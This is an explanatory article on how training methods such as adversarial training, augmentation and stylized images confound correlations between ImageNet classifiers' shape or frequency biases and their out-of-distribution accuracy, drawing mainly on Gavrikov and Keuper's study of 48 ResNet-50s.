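# How shared training methods distort comparisons of out-of-distribution generalization

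## What these studies measure and how they rank models

Out-of-distribution (OOD) generalization is how well a machine-learning model performs on data drawn from a different distribution than its training data. Researchers who want to explain it often run a correlational study. They collect a set of trained models (the model pool), measure a trait of each model (the model property), measure each model's accuracy on several OOD test sets, and calculate how strongly the property correlates with accuracy. If models with more of the property also score higher, it becomes a candidate explanation for generalization, and researchers sometimes train models to have more of it. Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, ran such a study on 48 image classifiers.

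Most of this work uses ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. A classifier's accuracy is the share of test images for which its first choice of class is right. The studies usually test ResNet-50, a convolutional neural network (CNN) architecture from 2015. An architecture is the layout of a network's layers, and people have trained this one in dozens of ways.

### In-distribution and out-of-distribution data

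Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, set the two kinds of data out formally. Let D be the distribution that supplies the training images and D′ a different one. A model f then has two accuracies:

$$\text{acc}_D(f) = P_{(x,y)\sim D}[f(x)=y], \qquad \text{acc}_{D'}(f) = P_{(x,y)\sim D'}[f(x)=y]$$

Here x is an image and y is its correct label. Researchers estimate in-distribution (ID) accuracy using images from D that they held out of training, and OOD accuracy using a sample from D′.

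ImageNet's annotators were told to collect only photographs, not paintings or drawings, so for a model trained on ImageNet, a new photograph of a lighthouse is ID and a cartoon of one is OOD, though the correct label is the same. In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2020) gathered thousands of renditions of objects from 200 ImageNet classes, partly through searches like "lighthouse cartoon". A ResNet-50 misclassified 7.9% of ordinary photographs in those classes and 63.9% of the renditions.

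The distinction between ID and OOD is partly a matter of convention. ImageNet-V2 is a newer set of photographs whose makers followed the original ImageNet collection procedure as closely as they could. Miller and colleagues count it as OOD, but Gavrikov and Keuper count it as ID, even though the accuracy of their standard ResNet-50 falls from 76.15% on the original test photographs to 63.14% on the new ones.

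### Shape bias, an example of a model property

Shape bias is the property that will come up most often. To measure it, Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made 1,280 images in which shape and texture belong to different classes. In one, a cat has the skin of an elephant. A standard ResNet-50 labels it an Indian elephant, and people mostly go by the shape. The score is

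$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{N_{\text{shape}}}{N_{\text{shape}} + N_{\text{texture}}}$$

where the counts are the decisions that match the shape's class and the texture's class. Human observers scored 95.9% and the ResNet-50 22.1%. Answers that match neither class drop out of the formula, so a model with 80 shape decisions and 20 texture decisions gets the same score as one with 800 and 200.

This measure is disputed. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) reports that a ResNet-50's reliance on texture is 0.49 on a new set of images, compared with 0.77 on the cue-conflict images. A correlation with "shape bias" is therefore a correlation with scores on one particular test.

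### The training methods

*ResNet strikes back* (Wightman, Touvron and Jégou, 2021) expresses a model's accuracy as a function of its architecture, its training and measurement noise. Here, "training method" means everything in the training term, including the objective, augmentation, recipe and data.

Standard training is close to the original 2015 recipe. It makes about 90 passes through ImageNet, randomly crops and mirrors the photographs, and adjusts the network's weights to raise the probability of the correct label. With the version in the PyTorch software library, a ResNet-50 reaches 76.1% accuracy on ImageNet.

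Augmentation alters the training images more heavily. *AugMix* (2019) applies random chains of simple operations to an image, blends the results, and adds a penalty when the model's output differs between versions of the same image. DeepAugment, from Hendrycks and colleagues, deliberately disturbs the internal workings of an image-to-image network and passes each image through it.

Training on stylized images has a larger effect in the same direction. Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting, which keeps the outlines but makes texture useless for identifying the class. A ResNet-50 trained only on the repainted pictures had a shape bias of 81%.

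Adversarial training uses images that an attack has slightly altered to make the model err. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a problem with two layers:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

The inner part searches for the change δ that most increases the loss L, which measures the model's error. The outer part adjusts the weights θ to reduce the loss on the altered images. S is the set of permitted changes, often all those that alter no pixel value by more than ε, the attack budget.

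Contrastive learning first trains a network without labels. *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020) introduced SimCLR, a contrastive method that makes two random variants of each image. Training pulls the network's internal representations of the two variants together and pushes them away from those of other images (*A Survey on Self-Supervised Representation Learning*, 2023). Researchers then use labels to fit a classifier on top of the network. With a linear classifier, SimCLR reached 76.5% accuracy on ImageNet.

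Modern training recipes keep the labels and the architecture and change nearly everything else. Wightman and colleagues' longest recipe makes 600 passes through the data, blends pairs of training images, and uses a different loss and a different optimizer (the rule for updating weights). It brought an unmodified ResNet-50 to 80.4% accuracy. When they repeated one recipe with 100 random seeds, the standard deviation was about 0.1 points, so a gap of more than four points between recipes is far larger than the variation between seeds.

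### The benchmarks

The table gives the main test sets with the scores that Gavrikov and Keuper measured for a ResNet-50 with standard training.

| Benchmark | Content | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation set (ID) | Held-out photographs | 76.15% |
| ImageNet-C | Photographs with noise, blur, weather and digital damage | 41.12% |
| ImageNet-R | Paintings, toys, cartoons and other renditions | 36.16% |
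| ImageNet-Sketch | Black-and-white sketches | 24.09% |
| ImageNet-A | Unaltered photographs that are hard to classify | 0.03% |
| Stylized ImageNet | Repainted photographs, 16 broad classes | 37.12% |
| PGD accuracy | Photographs altered by an attack on the model under test | 18.39% |

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) built ImageNet-C in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* by applying 15 kinds of corruption at five severities to the validation photographs. They also supplied four extra kinds, so some studies report 19, and they discouraged training on the test corruptions. ImageNet-R contains 30,000 renditions, including the cartoon lighthouses. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2019) built ImageNet-Sketch in *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power* by collecting 50 sketches for each of the 1,000 classes. Stylized ImageNet,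 the repainted set described above, is used here as a test.

The standard ResNet-50 scores near zero on ImageNet-A because closely related models were used to filter the dataset's photographs. For *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) downloaded photographs and threw out those that a pair of ResNet-50s classified correctly. Of 81,413 dragonfly photographs, 8,925 survived this filter, and 80 went into the set after further selection.

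PGD accuracy has no fixed set of images. Projected gradient descent (PGD) starts from a photograph and repeats one step:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x^t + \alpha \,\text{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

The gradient ∇ gives the direction in which to change each pixel to increase the loss. The attack takes a step of size α in that direction, and the projection Π brings the image back within the budget if the step exceeds it. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes PGD as the standard benchmark attack. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) points out that the result is an upper bound on a model's true robustness, because a better attack might find a harmful change that PGD missed. The result also depends on the budget. Gavrikov and Keuper allowed 0.5/255 of the pixel range, since models without adversarial training are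 very easy to attack. The RobustBench ImageNet leaderboard allows 4/255, eight times as much.

A model's rank depends on the score used as well as the test. Hendrycks and colleagues compared ten models on photographs and renditions of the same 200 classes. The adversarially trained model ranked last by OOD accuracy, with an error of 68.6% on renditions. It ranked first when scored by the gap between the two error rates, which was 43.5 points, compared with 56.0 for the standard ResNet-50. Its gap was the smallest because its error on plain photographs had risen to 25.1%.

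### Three correlation coefficients

Suppose a study has n models, with property values x₁ to xₙ and OOD accuracies y₁ to yₙ. Pearson's correlation measures how close the points lie to a straight line:

$$r = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left(\frac{x_i-\bar{x}}{s_x}\right)\left(\frac{y_i-\bar{y}}{s_y}\right)$$

A bar marks an average, and s is the standard deviation (calculated by dividing by n), which measures how widely the values spread around that average. The coefficient runs from −1 to 1. Spearman's correlation is Pearson's applied to ranks instead of raw values, so it registers any steadily rising relation, straight or curved. If no two models tie, it reduces to

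$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where dᵢ is the difference between model i's two ranks. Kendall's coefficient looks at pairs of models. A pair is concordant if the model with the higher property value also has the higher accuracy, and discordant if it has the lower one. With C concordant and D discordant pairs,

$$\tau = \frac{C-D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

again without ties. Five invented models show the arithmetic.

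| Model | Training | Shape bias | Rank | OOD accuracy | Rank | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Standard | 0.20 | 1 | 24% | 2 | −1 |
| B | Standard | 0.25 | 2 | 22% | 1 | 1 |
| C | Augmentation | 0.30 | 3 | 29% | 3 | 0 |
| D | Stylized | 0.50 | 4 | 33% | 5 | −1 |
| E | Stylized | 0.80 | 5 | 30% | 4 | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 4, so ρ = 1 − (6 × 4)/(5 × 24) = 0.8. Five models make ten pairs, of which only A–B and D–E are discordant, so τ = (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. Pearson's r is 0.66, lower than Spearman's ρ mainly because model E has by far the highest shape bias but not a correspondingly high accuracy. All three coefficients describe the same data, so a τ of 0.6 is not a weaker finding here than a ρ of 0.8. All three can also miss a relation that rises and then falls.

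### The permutation test

With so few models, a high coefficient may be luck. The permutation test checks this by keeping the shape biases fixed, shuffling the accuracies among the models, and recomputing the coefficient. Five accuracies have 5! = 120 possible orders. Eight of them give a Spearman correlation (ρ) of 0.8 or more, and another eight give −0.8 or less. The two-sided p-value is the share of orders whose coefficient is at least as far from zero as the observed one. For a ρ of 0.8, that is 16/120, or about 0.13, which is not significant at the usual threshold of 0.05.

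There are more than 10⁶¹ ways to order 48 models, so a computer draws a large random sample of the orders rather than trying them all. Gavrikov and Keuper used Spearman's coefficient with a two-sided permutation test of this kind. The test assumes that, if there were no real link, any accuracy could equally well have gone with any model. Near-copies in the pool make that assumption less plausible. A small p-value makes chance an unlikely explanation for the link, but it doesn't show what produced it.

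### Three questions behind one correlation

People often ask a single correlation to answer three different questions, and the sections that follow test each distortion against all three.

*Does the property predict OOD accuracy across existing models?* Someone choosing among models to download only needs the answer to this question. The best-known predictor is ID accuracy. Across 219 ImageNet models, Miller and colleagues found that a linear fit on ID accuracy explained 99.6% of the variation in ImageNet-V2 accuracy, after they rescaled both accuracies. The answer applies only to the test set studied. On tissue slides from a new hospital, models with 95% ID accuracy scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance on that task, to 95%.

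In the invented pool, shape bias does not predict OOD accuracy among models trained the same way. Only two pairs, A–B and D–E, share a training method, and in both the model with more shape bias has the lower accuracy. In the other eight pairs, the models were trained differently and the one with more shape bias has the higher accuracy. The pooled ρ of 0.8 would therefore mislead a team that has settled on its training method and wants to pick the best of several runs.

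*Would changing the property change OOD accuracy?* This is a causal question, and anyone who designs a training method around a property assumes the answer is yes. *Promoting Shape Bias in CNNs* (2025) tries to improve robustness to corruptions by raising shape bias. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) still lists texture and shape bias as a major explanation for this robustness, while citing Gavrikov and Keuper as evidence against it. An experiment can get closer to an answer than a correlation can, but it has to change the property and little else. When Geirhos and colleagues trained on stylized images, shape bias rose from 22% to 81% and the network coped better with almost every distortion they tried except blur. But shape bias was not the only thing that changed, because stylizing the images altered everything the network could learn from its training data.

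## The case of 48 image classifiers with one architecture

Geirhos and colleagues concluded from their stylized-image experiment that networks that rely more on shape are more robust. They argued that noise or snow easily disturbs a texture but leaves an object's outline fairly intact. Gavrikov and Keuper tested this conclusion, and similar ones about spatial frequency, on their 48 classifiers with the same architecture. Many of the correlations reported in earlier studies disappeared, and others held only among models with adversarial training.

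### The shape-bias claim

Part of the evidence for shape bias came from ImageNet-C, the set of corrupted photographs. Geirhos and colleagues reported corruption error, an error rate scaled so that an older network, AlexNet, scores 100. A standard ResNet-50 scored 76.7. A ResNet-50 trained on both stylized and ordinary images scored 69.3, with strong improvements on 13 of the 15 corruptions, none of which it had seen in training. After further training on ordinary photographs, its accuracy on ImageNet itself was 76.72%, compared with 76.13% for the standard network.

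However, the network with the 81% shape bias was a different one, trained only on stylized images. When Gavrikov and Keuper later ran these networks on ImageNet-C, the stylized-only network classified 39.76% of the images correctly, slightly below the standard network's 41.12%. The network trained on both kinds of images reached 46.91%. So accuracy on this benchmark did not consistently rise with shape bias, even among networks from the original experiment.

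### Critical-band masking

The second claim is about spatial frequency, the number of light-dark cycles that fit across an image. Low frequencies carry the coarse layout and high frequencies the fine detail. In *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023) asked which frequencies 14 people and 76 networks need to recognize objects. They used critical-band masking, a method from hearing research that adds noise to one frequency band at a time and measures how much the observer's performance drops.

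The test images were 1,100 ImageNet pictures from 16 broad categories, turned gray and cut to 20% contrast so that strong noise would not push pixels past black or white. Random noise was then added from one of seven frequency bands, centered at 1.75, 3.5, 7, 14, 28, 56 and 112 cycles per image. Each band is one octave wide, so its highest frequency is twice its lowest. There were 29 conditions, made up of four noise strengths in each of the seven bands and one condition without noise.

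People and networks sorted the pictures into the 16 categories. For each band, the researchers found the noise strength at which accuracy fell to 50%. If weak noise is enough, the observer depends heavily on that band. They put these thresholds on a scale from 0 (even the strongest noise was not enough) to 4 (the weakest was enough) and fitted a bell curve:

$$f(x) = A\,e^{-(x-\mu)^2/2\sigma^2}$$

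Here x is the number of octaves above 1.75 cycles per image. The curve is the observer's channel, and the study describes it by three properties:

$$\text{bandwidth} = 2\sigma\sqrt{\ln 4}, \qquad \text{center frequency} = 1.75 \times 2^{\mu}, \qquad \text{peak noise sensitivity} = 2^{A-4}$$

The human channel was 1.00 octave wide. The networks' channels ranged from 2.30 octaves for a vision transformer to 5.98 octaves for an adversarially trained ResNet-50. The widest channel covered most of the range the test can detect.

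Across all 76 networks, the three properties together explained 51% of the variance in shape bias, and networks with narrower channels relied more on shape. Robustness to attack was harder to explain. Only peak noise sensitivity was significantly related to PGD accuracy across all the networks. But the adversarially trained networks stood apart from the others in the plots, so Subramanian and colleagues fitted them separately. Within this group, the three properties explained 66% of the variance in PGD accuracy.

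That group consists of ten versions of ResNet-50 that differ only in their attack budget. Bandwidth and peak noise sensitivity were each significantly related to PGD accuracy in this group, even after correction for multiple tests. Still, the 66% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because with ten independent networks, three predictors unrelated to robustness would explain a third of the variance on average.

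Larger budgets made the networks more robust but also widened their channels, moving them further from the width of the human channel. Subramanian and colleagues nevertheless suggested that networks with narrower channels might be more robust, and left open whether the relation was causal.

### The pool and the tests

Gavrikov and Keuper objected that some earlier studies had mixed architectures, so a correlation might reflect the architecture, and that others had looked at only one kind of training or one benchmark. They also objected that some researchers had copied scores from publications that resized and cropped the test images differently.

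Their own pool contains only unmodified ResNet-50s. They excluded models trained on data from outside ImageNet because that data might resemble the test images. They ran every model on the same system and prepared the images the same way. They sorted the models into seven categories.

| Category | Models | ImageNet accuracy | PGD accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 15 | 54.53–75.81% | 18.88–66.39% |
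| Augmentation | 12 | 67.22–78.09% | 16.08–50.70% |
| Modern recipes | 10 | 77.55–80.34% | 23.32–39.90% |
| Contrastive learning | 6 | 68.91–75.31% | 13.26–27.79% |
| Stylized images | 3 | 60.18–76.72% | 12.33–22.47% |
| Standard training | 1 | 76.15% | 18.39% |
| Frozen random filters | 1 | 74.76% | 16.18% |

The last model keeps its convolution filters at random values throughout training. Ten of the adversarially trained models use a limit on the overall size of the change to an image (the ℓ2 norm), and five use a limit on the change to each pixel (the ℓ∞ norm). One of the ten has a limit of zero, which is equivalent to ordinary training.

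The benchmarks form four groups, and a model's score in each is its average accuracy:

- **In-distribution:** the ImageNet validation set, ImageNet-V2, and ImageNet-ReaL, which is the validation set with corrected labels.
- **Robustness:** ImageNet-C, ImageNet-A, and ImageNet-C̄, which adds ten further corruptions.
- **Concepts:** ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and Stylized ImageNet.
- **Adversarial robustness:** PGD accuracy, with an attack of 40 steps.

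For each property and each group of benchmarks, Gavrikov and Keuper calculated Spearman's correlation separately over all 48 models, the 15 adversarially trained ones, and the other 33. They counted a correlation as zero if the permutation test gave a p-value of 0.05 or more.

PGD accuracy should be grouped separately because it barely correlates with accuracy on the other benchmarks. Excluding PGD and Stylized ImageNet, ImageNet accuracy had an average correlation of 0.79 with the rest. A property that predicts resistance to adversarial attacks may therefore be a poor predictor of accuracy on sketches or snowy images.

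### Shape bias

Across all 48 models, shape bias had a strong negative correlation with in-distribution accuracy. Gavrikov and Keuper describe this as the only regular pattern they found for shape bias and add that it does not prove causation.

Training method is an obvious alternative explanation. The nine models with the highest ImageNet accuracy all used modern recipes. Of the five with the lowest accuracy, four were trained adversarially with large perturbation budgets, which raises shape bias, and the fifth was trained only on stylized images. The modern recipes did not gain their accuracy by making the networks much more texture-biased. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, which tested many of the same models, reports a shape bias of 0.19 to 0.22 for the recipe-trained networks, compared with 0.22 for the standard ResNet-50.

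Among the adversarially trained models, accuracy rises with shape bias up to a point and then falls. The table lists the model with a budget of zero and the five with a limit per pixel. Budgets are in units of 1/255 of the pixel range.

| Training budget | Shape bias | ImageNet accuracy | PGD accuracy | Points lost to the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.21 | 75.81% | 18.88% | 56.93 |
| 0.5 | 0.37 | 73.74% | 65.11% | 8.63 |
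| 1 | 0.45 | 72.04% | 66.39% | 5.65 |
| 2 | 0.54 | 69.09% | 65.25% | 3.84 |
| 4 | 0.62 | 63.87% | 61.22% | 2.65 |
| 8 | 0.72 | 54.53% | 52.57% | 1.96 |

PGD accuracy peaks at a shape bias of 0.45. Gavrikov and Keuper suggest that shape bias may limit adversarial robustness, with a balance of shape and texture working best. But the last column shows that the attack does less and less damage as the budget grows. The most shape-biased models therefore score lower because they misclassify more photographs before any attack, not because they are easier to attack. The budget determines how much shape bias a model acquires, how well it resists the attack and how much ordinary accuracy it loses, and this alone could produce the curve.

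Spearman's coefficient captures little of this pattern. For the 15 adversarially trained models, the points lie close to a smooth curve, but the correlation between shape bias and PGD accuracy in the published scores is about 0.44, which is not significant with so few models.

Among the other 33 models, shape bias correlated only with the concept benchmarks, and moderately. That correlation is plausible, since sketches and cartoons lack the textures of the original photographs. Shape bias had no significant correlation with PGD accuracy, but these 33 models were trained with different methods. For the 12 augmentation models alone, the published scores give a correlation of about 0.90 between shape bias and PGD accuracy. It is no longer significant when models trained with other methods are included. For example, the network trained only on stylized images has a shape bias of 0.81 and a PGD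 accuracy of 12.33%, while a recipe-trained network with a shape bias of 0.17 reaches 39.90%.

Only strongly texture-biased models made significant gains on ImageNet-A, the set of naturally difficult photographs. Even there, texture bias did not guarantee a good score, since the most texture-biased model, with a shape bias of 0.13, scored 10.4 points below the best one.

### Low and high frequencies

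To measure spectral bias, Gavrikov and Keuper kept only the lowest 10, 20, 30 or 40% of frequencies in the validation photographs. Low-frequency bias is the accuracy on the filtered images divided by the accuracy on the originals, averaged over the four filters. They calculated high-frequency bias the same way, using filters that remove the low frequencies. The standard ResNet-50 has a low-frequency bias of 0.63 and a high-frequency bias of 0.01.

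Across all the models, low-frequency bias correlated with PGD accuracy but had no meaningful correlation with the other three groups of benchmarks. The correlation with PGD accuracy makes sense, because attacks on ImageNet models mostly alter high frequencies. The lack of correlation elsewhere is partly due to opposite trends on the robustness benchmarks, where more low-frequency bias went with lower accuracy among adversarially trained models and higher accuracy among the others.

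In the published scores, the correlation between low-frequency bias and ImageNet-C accuracy reverses from about −0.88 for the 15 adversarially trained models to about +0.66 for the 12 augmentation models. Among the adversarially trained models, low-frequency bias rises from 0.62 to 0.78 as the attack budget grows, and accuracy on ordinary and corrupted photographs drops. The model trained with both DeepAugment and AugMix has an even higher low-frequency bias, 0.84, and the best ImageNet-C accuracy in the pool, 59.53%. Researchers would therefore have reached opposite conclusions about low frequencies depending on which group they studied.

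The most surprising result was that high-frequency bias had a moderate to strong positive correlation with every group of benchmarks except adversarial robustness, where the correlation was negative. People can hardly see anything in the high-frequency images, and even the best model classified only about 9% of them correctly. The coefficients overstate how regular the relationship is, because benchmark accuracy climbs steeply as a model begins to use high frequencies and then levels off or falls.

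Adversarially trained models have almost no high-frequency bias, so they cluster at one end of these plots. Gavrikov and Keuper rejected a connection with adversarial robustness because models with almost no high-frequency bias ranged widely in PGD accuracy. They also worried that the positive correlations might come from shortcuts, which are patterns in the dataset that happen to predict the class, but they thought it unlikely that so many different test sets would contain the same shortcuts.

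### The critical band in the larger pool

The original masking test requires at least 50% accuracy before any noise is added, and adversarially trained networks do badly on low-contrast images. Gavrikov and Keuper therefore divided each model's accuracy by its accuracy on the noise-free, low-contrast images. They also used all 1,000 classes and tested all 50,000 validation images in every condition, compared with about 30 or 40 images in the original. With so many classes, the accuracy correction was necessary, because without it the fitted bandwidths of the standard ResNet-50 and all 15 adversarially trained models exceeded 11,000 octaves.

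With the corrected test, narrower bands correlated with better in-distribution and robustness scores, and wider bands with better adversarial robustness. There were many outliers, and the model with the narrowest band was often not the best. Some trends appeared only because the pool included adversarially trained models. Center frequency did not correlate significantly with any group of benchmarks. Peak noise sensitivity was close to 1 for most models, so the researchers doubted that it measures anything useful in a pool like theirs.

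When they ran the original version of the test on the same pool, they found no reasonable correlation for any of the three properties, except among adversarially trained models. This agrees with the findings of Subramanian and colleagues, and it shows how much the 66% depends on the group of models tested.

### The eleven most robust models

Gavrikov and Keuper warn that their correlations for adversarial robustness may be spurious because the top performers are all adversarially trained. The 11 most accurate of the 48 models under PGD attack were adversarially trained and scored between 52.57% and 66.39%. The next model, trained with the augmentation method NoisyMix, scored 50.70%. The other four adversarially trained models had the smallest budgets of the 15, including one with a budget of zero.

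The averages are just as far apart, at 53.6% for the 15 adversarially trained models and 27.0% for the other 33. Adversarial training also raises shape bias and low-frequency bias and nearly eliminates high-frequency bias. Across all 48 models, any trait that adversarial training produces will tend to correlate with PGD accuracy, whether or not the trait contributes to it. Restricting the comparison to the eleven best models does not help, because among them shape bias correlates negatively with PGD accuracy.

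The correlation can still help with prediction. A shape bias of 0.5 is some evidence that a ResNet-50 of unknown origin resists attacks, but mainly because it indicates how the model was trained.

### What the pool can't settle

The 15 adversarially trained models share all their hyperparameters except the attack settings. Gavrikov and Keuper call this a possible limitation because the strong patterns within that group may come from the shared training setup rather than from adversarial training in general. They say they can neither prove nor rule out a causal link with this pool of models, and they ask for closer studies of adversarial training. Their main conclusion is only that no single one of these properties explains generalization across all the benchmarks, though a property could still help in combination with others.

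They repeated the analysis on ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, using models trained only on the standard ImageNet data, and report results in line with those for ResNet-50. This suggests that the weak overall correlations are not specific to ResNet-50. The transformers came from five sources, none of which used adversarial training, so this analysis can't test whether the split between adversarially trained and other models also appears in ViT-B/16.

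### Later re-analyses

Several later studies question how shape bias is measured. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* compares 32 ResNet-50s, 12 of them adversarially trained. Adversarial training produced a clear shift toward shape on the cue-conflict images (p = 0.00005) but no significant shift on the study's new images, which present shape and texture separately (p = 0.49).

The formula for shape bias explains part of the difference, because a model can have a much higher shape bias without being better at recognizing shapes. The new test also scores sensitivity to each cue separately, by averaging 1 divided by the rank that the model gives to the correct class. The model with the largest ℓ2 budget had a cue-conflict shape bias of 0.74, compared with 0.22 for the standard network, but it was less sensitive to both shape (0.43 compared with 0.56) and texture (0.50 compared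 with 0.57).

The new images also reverse the relation between shape preference and in-distribution accuracy among models with the same architecture but different training. On cue-conflict images, the more accurate of these models tended to prefer texture, as Gavrikov and Keuper had found, but on the new images they tended to prefer shape. When the architecture varied, higher accuracy went with shape preference on both sets of images. However, the researchers validated their test partly by its agreement with their expectations, and they expected adversarial training to have no particular effect on shape preference.

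*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) removed one cue at a time instead of setting two against each other. A standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when texture was smoothed away, but only 28% when images were cut into a six-by-six grid and shuffled, which destroys local shape. With a modern training recipe, the same architecture kept 62% after the same shuffling. So this measure of what a network relies on also depends heavily on training method. The test used images that a ResNet-50 classified with high confidence, which may have affected the comparison.

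Four networks in *Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition* (2025) fit the finding that shape bias can lower ordinary accuracy. Networks trained on stylized images were more robust than networks trained on shuffled patches, but less accurate on the original data.

The same problem arises with a much larger pool of models. Darvishi-Bayazi, Arefin and colleagues (2024), in *VFA*, measured more than 1,200 models and found that average accuracy on 17 OOD datasets had a correlation of −0.4 with bandwidth and 0.13 with shape bias. They did not hold architecture or training method fixed. Larger models had narrower bands, as did models trained on a version of ImageNet with about 22,000 classes, so the correlation with bandwidth may reflect model size and training data. Even taken at face value, it accounts for only 16% of the variance in accuracy.

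The most direct follow-up on spatial frequency is an experiment by Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026), reported in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*. They began with seven networks trained to imitate activity in different areas of the human visual cortex, along with four controls. They estimated each network's reliance on a frequency band from the share of an attack's energy in that band. Reliance on the band that people use, 28 to 56 cycles per image, had a Spearman correlation of 0.98 with adversarial robustness.

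They then trained new networks to rely on that band by replacing 30% or 50% of the training images with versions that kept its structure and scrambled the rest. Robustness did not improve, and sometimes fell. Training networks to rely on low frequencies improved robustness modestly, although it changed their frequency profile far more than training them to imitate the brain had.

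## Benchmarks that favour one training method

In the pool of 48 classifiers, the top models on a benchmark often share a training method. The 11 best on PGD accuracy were all adversarially trained, the two best on Stylized ImageNet had trained on stylized images, and the ten best on ImageNet-A used modern recipes. One reason is that each benchmark is more similar to the training data of some methods than of others. A model can do well on noisy photographs because it generalizes or because it trained on very similar images, and it isn't possible to tell which from its accuracy alone.

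### Training on the same kind of image as the test

Stylized ImageNet is the clearest case. Its training and test images were made with the same style transfer process and differ only in the original photographs. In Gavrikov and Keuper's published results, the two networks trained on stylized images score 90.88% and 91.00%, while no other model exceeds 64.50%.

The pool also includes a version of the 91.00% network that was trained further on ordinary photographs. It scores 45.00% on Stylized ImageNet. The same further training lowered scores on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch by less than 3 points, so most of the advantage was specific to Stylized ImageNet, the test that matches the network's original training.

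Stylized ImageNet alone changes the ranking on the concept benchmarks. The two stylized networks rank first and second of 48 by average accuracy on ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and Stylized ImageNet, but eighth and twelfth if Stylized ImageNet is left out.

PGD accuracy gives adversarially trained models a similar advantage, because their training runs the same kind of search for harmful changes as the test. They benefit even when the limits on those changes differ between training and test. The network with the top score, 66.39%, was trained with twice the limit per pixel that the test allows, and networks trained with a limit on the overall size of the change reach up to 64.37%. Adversarial training therefore generalizes across attacks of this family, but not to ImageNet-C, where the model with the best PGD accuracy scores 38.82%, 2.3 points below the standard network.

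### Augmentations that resemble the test corruptions

Researchers who test on ImageNet-C usually exclude from training any augmentation identical to one of its corruptions. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, showed that this may not be enough. They trained networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and tested them on images with motion blur. None of the networks had trained on motion blur, but those trained with geometric augmentations, such as shifts, did much better than a standard network. Color augmentations did not help. The training procedure overlaid several altered copies of each image, and a photograph overlaid with shifted copies of itself looks blurred.

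To measure this resemblance, Mintun and colleagues used the last hidden layer of a network trained with only standard augmentation. They described each transformation t, whether an augmentation or a corruption, by how it shifts the network's representation of an image on average:

$$f(t) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\hat{f}(t(x)) - \hat{f}(x)\big]$$

Here f̂(x) is the representation of image x. The minimal sample distance between an augmentation method and a corruption is

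$$d_{\text{MSD}} = \min_{a \in A} \big\lVert f(a) - \mathbb{E}_{c}[f(c)] \big\rVert$$

where A is a sample of 100,000 transformations that the method can produce, and the second term is the average position of the corruption c over its random variations.

The formula uses the closest augmentation rather than the average one because a few similar training examples can greatly reduce error. When Mintun and colleagues trained on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, the error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the training images contained it. An augmentation method can therefore do much better on a benchmark if it even occasionally produces images similar to the test corruption.

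They then trained a network with each of the 512 possible subsets of nine simple augmentations. For 12 of the 15 corruptions, the Spearman correlation between distance and error was above 0.6. Brightness was an exception, perhaps because the features represent it poorly. The networks differed only in their augmentations, so these correlations are stronger evidence than a correlation across downloaded models. Published methods mostly followed the same trend. Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to square patches of the image, was close to the noise corruptions and to glass blur, which shuffles pixels.

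### A new set of corruptions

If resemblance explains part of the gains on ImageNet-C, the gains should shrink on corruptions that look different. Mintun and colleagues built ImageNet-C̄ to test this. They designed 30 new corruptions and kept the ten most dissimilar to ImageNet-C in the same feature space. They chose severities so that a network trained with standard augmentation would have about the same error rate on both sets, and they fixed the procedure before looking at results for any other augmentation method.

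The table gives the error rates of eight ResNet-50s, with ranks from best to worst.

| Training | ImageNet-C error | Rank | ImageNet-C̄ error | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 41.0% | 1 | 48.3% | 1 |
| DeepAugment | 46.6% | 2 | 51.0% | 2 |
| ANT (learned noise) | 48.8% | 3 | 53.9% | 4 |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 4 | 52.4% | 3 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 5 | 56.6% | 7 |
| Stylized and ordinary images | 52.4% | 6 | 55.8% | 6 |
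| AutoAugment (learned mix of operations) | 55.0% | 7 | 55.7% | 5 |
| Standard augmentation | 58.1% | 8 | 57.7% | 8 |

Every specialized method did worse on the new corruptions, but by very different amounts. Patch Gaussian's advantage over standard augmentation fell from 8.8 points to 1.1, while AutoAugment's fell only from 3.1 to 2.0. The two best methods kept their places, though the advantage of DeepAugment with AugMix fell from 17.1 points to 9.4. Some of the smaller changes in rank mean little. AutoAugment and stylized training differ by 0.1 points on ImageNet-C̄, less than the variation between runs. The ANT and DeepAugment networks also came from other researchers, who used different training settings.

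The new corruptions might instead be harder for any robust model. Mintun and colleagues tested this with five models that do not rely mainly on augmentation. Three had lower error on ImageNet-C̄ than on ImageNet-C, and the other two had error only 0.1 and 1.1 points higher.

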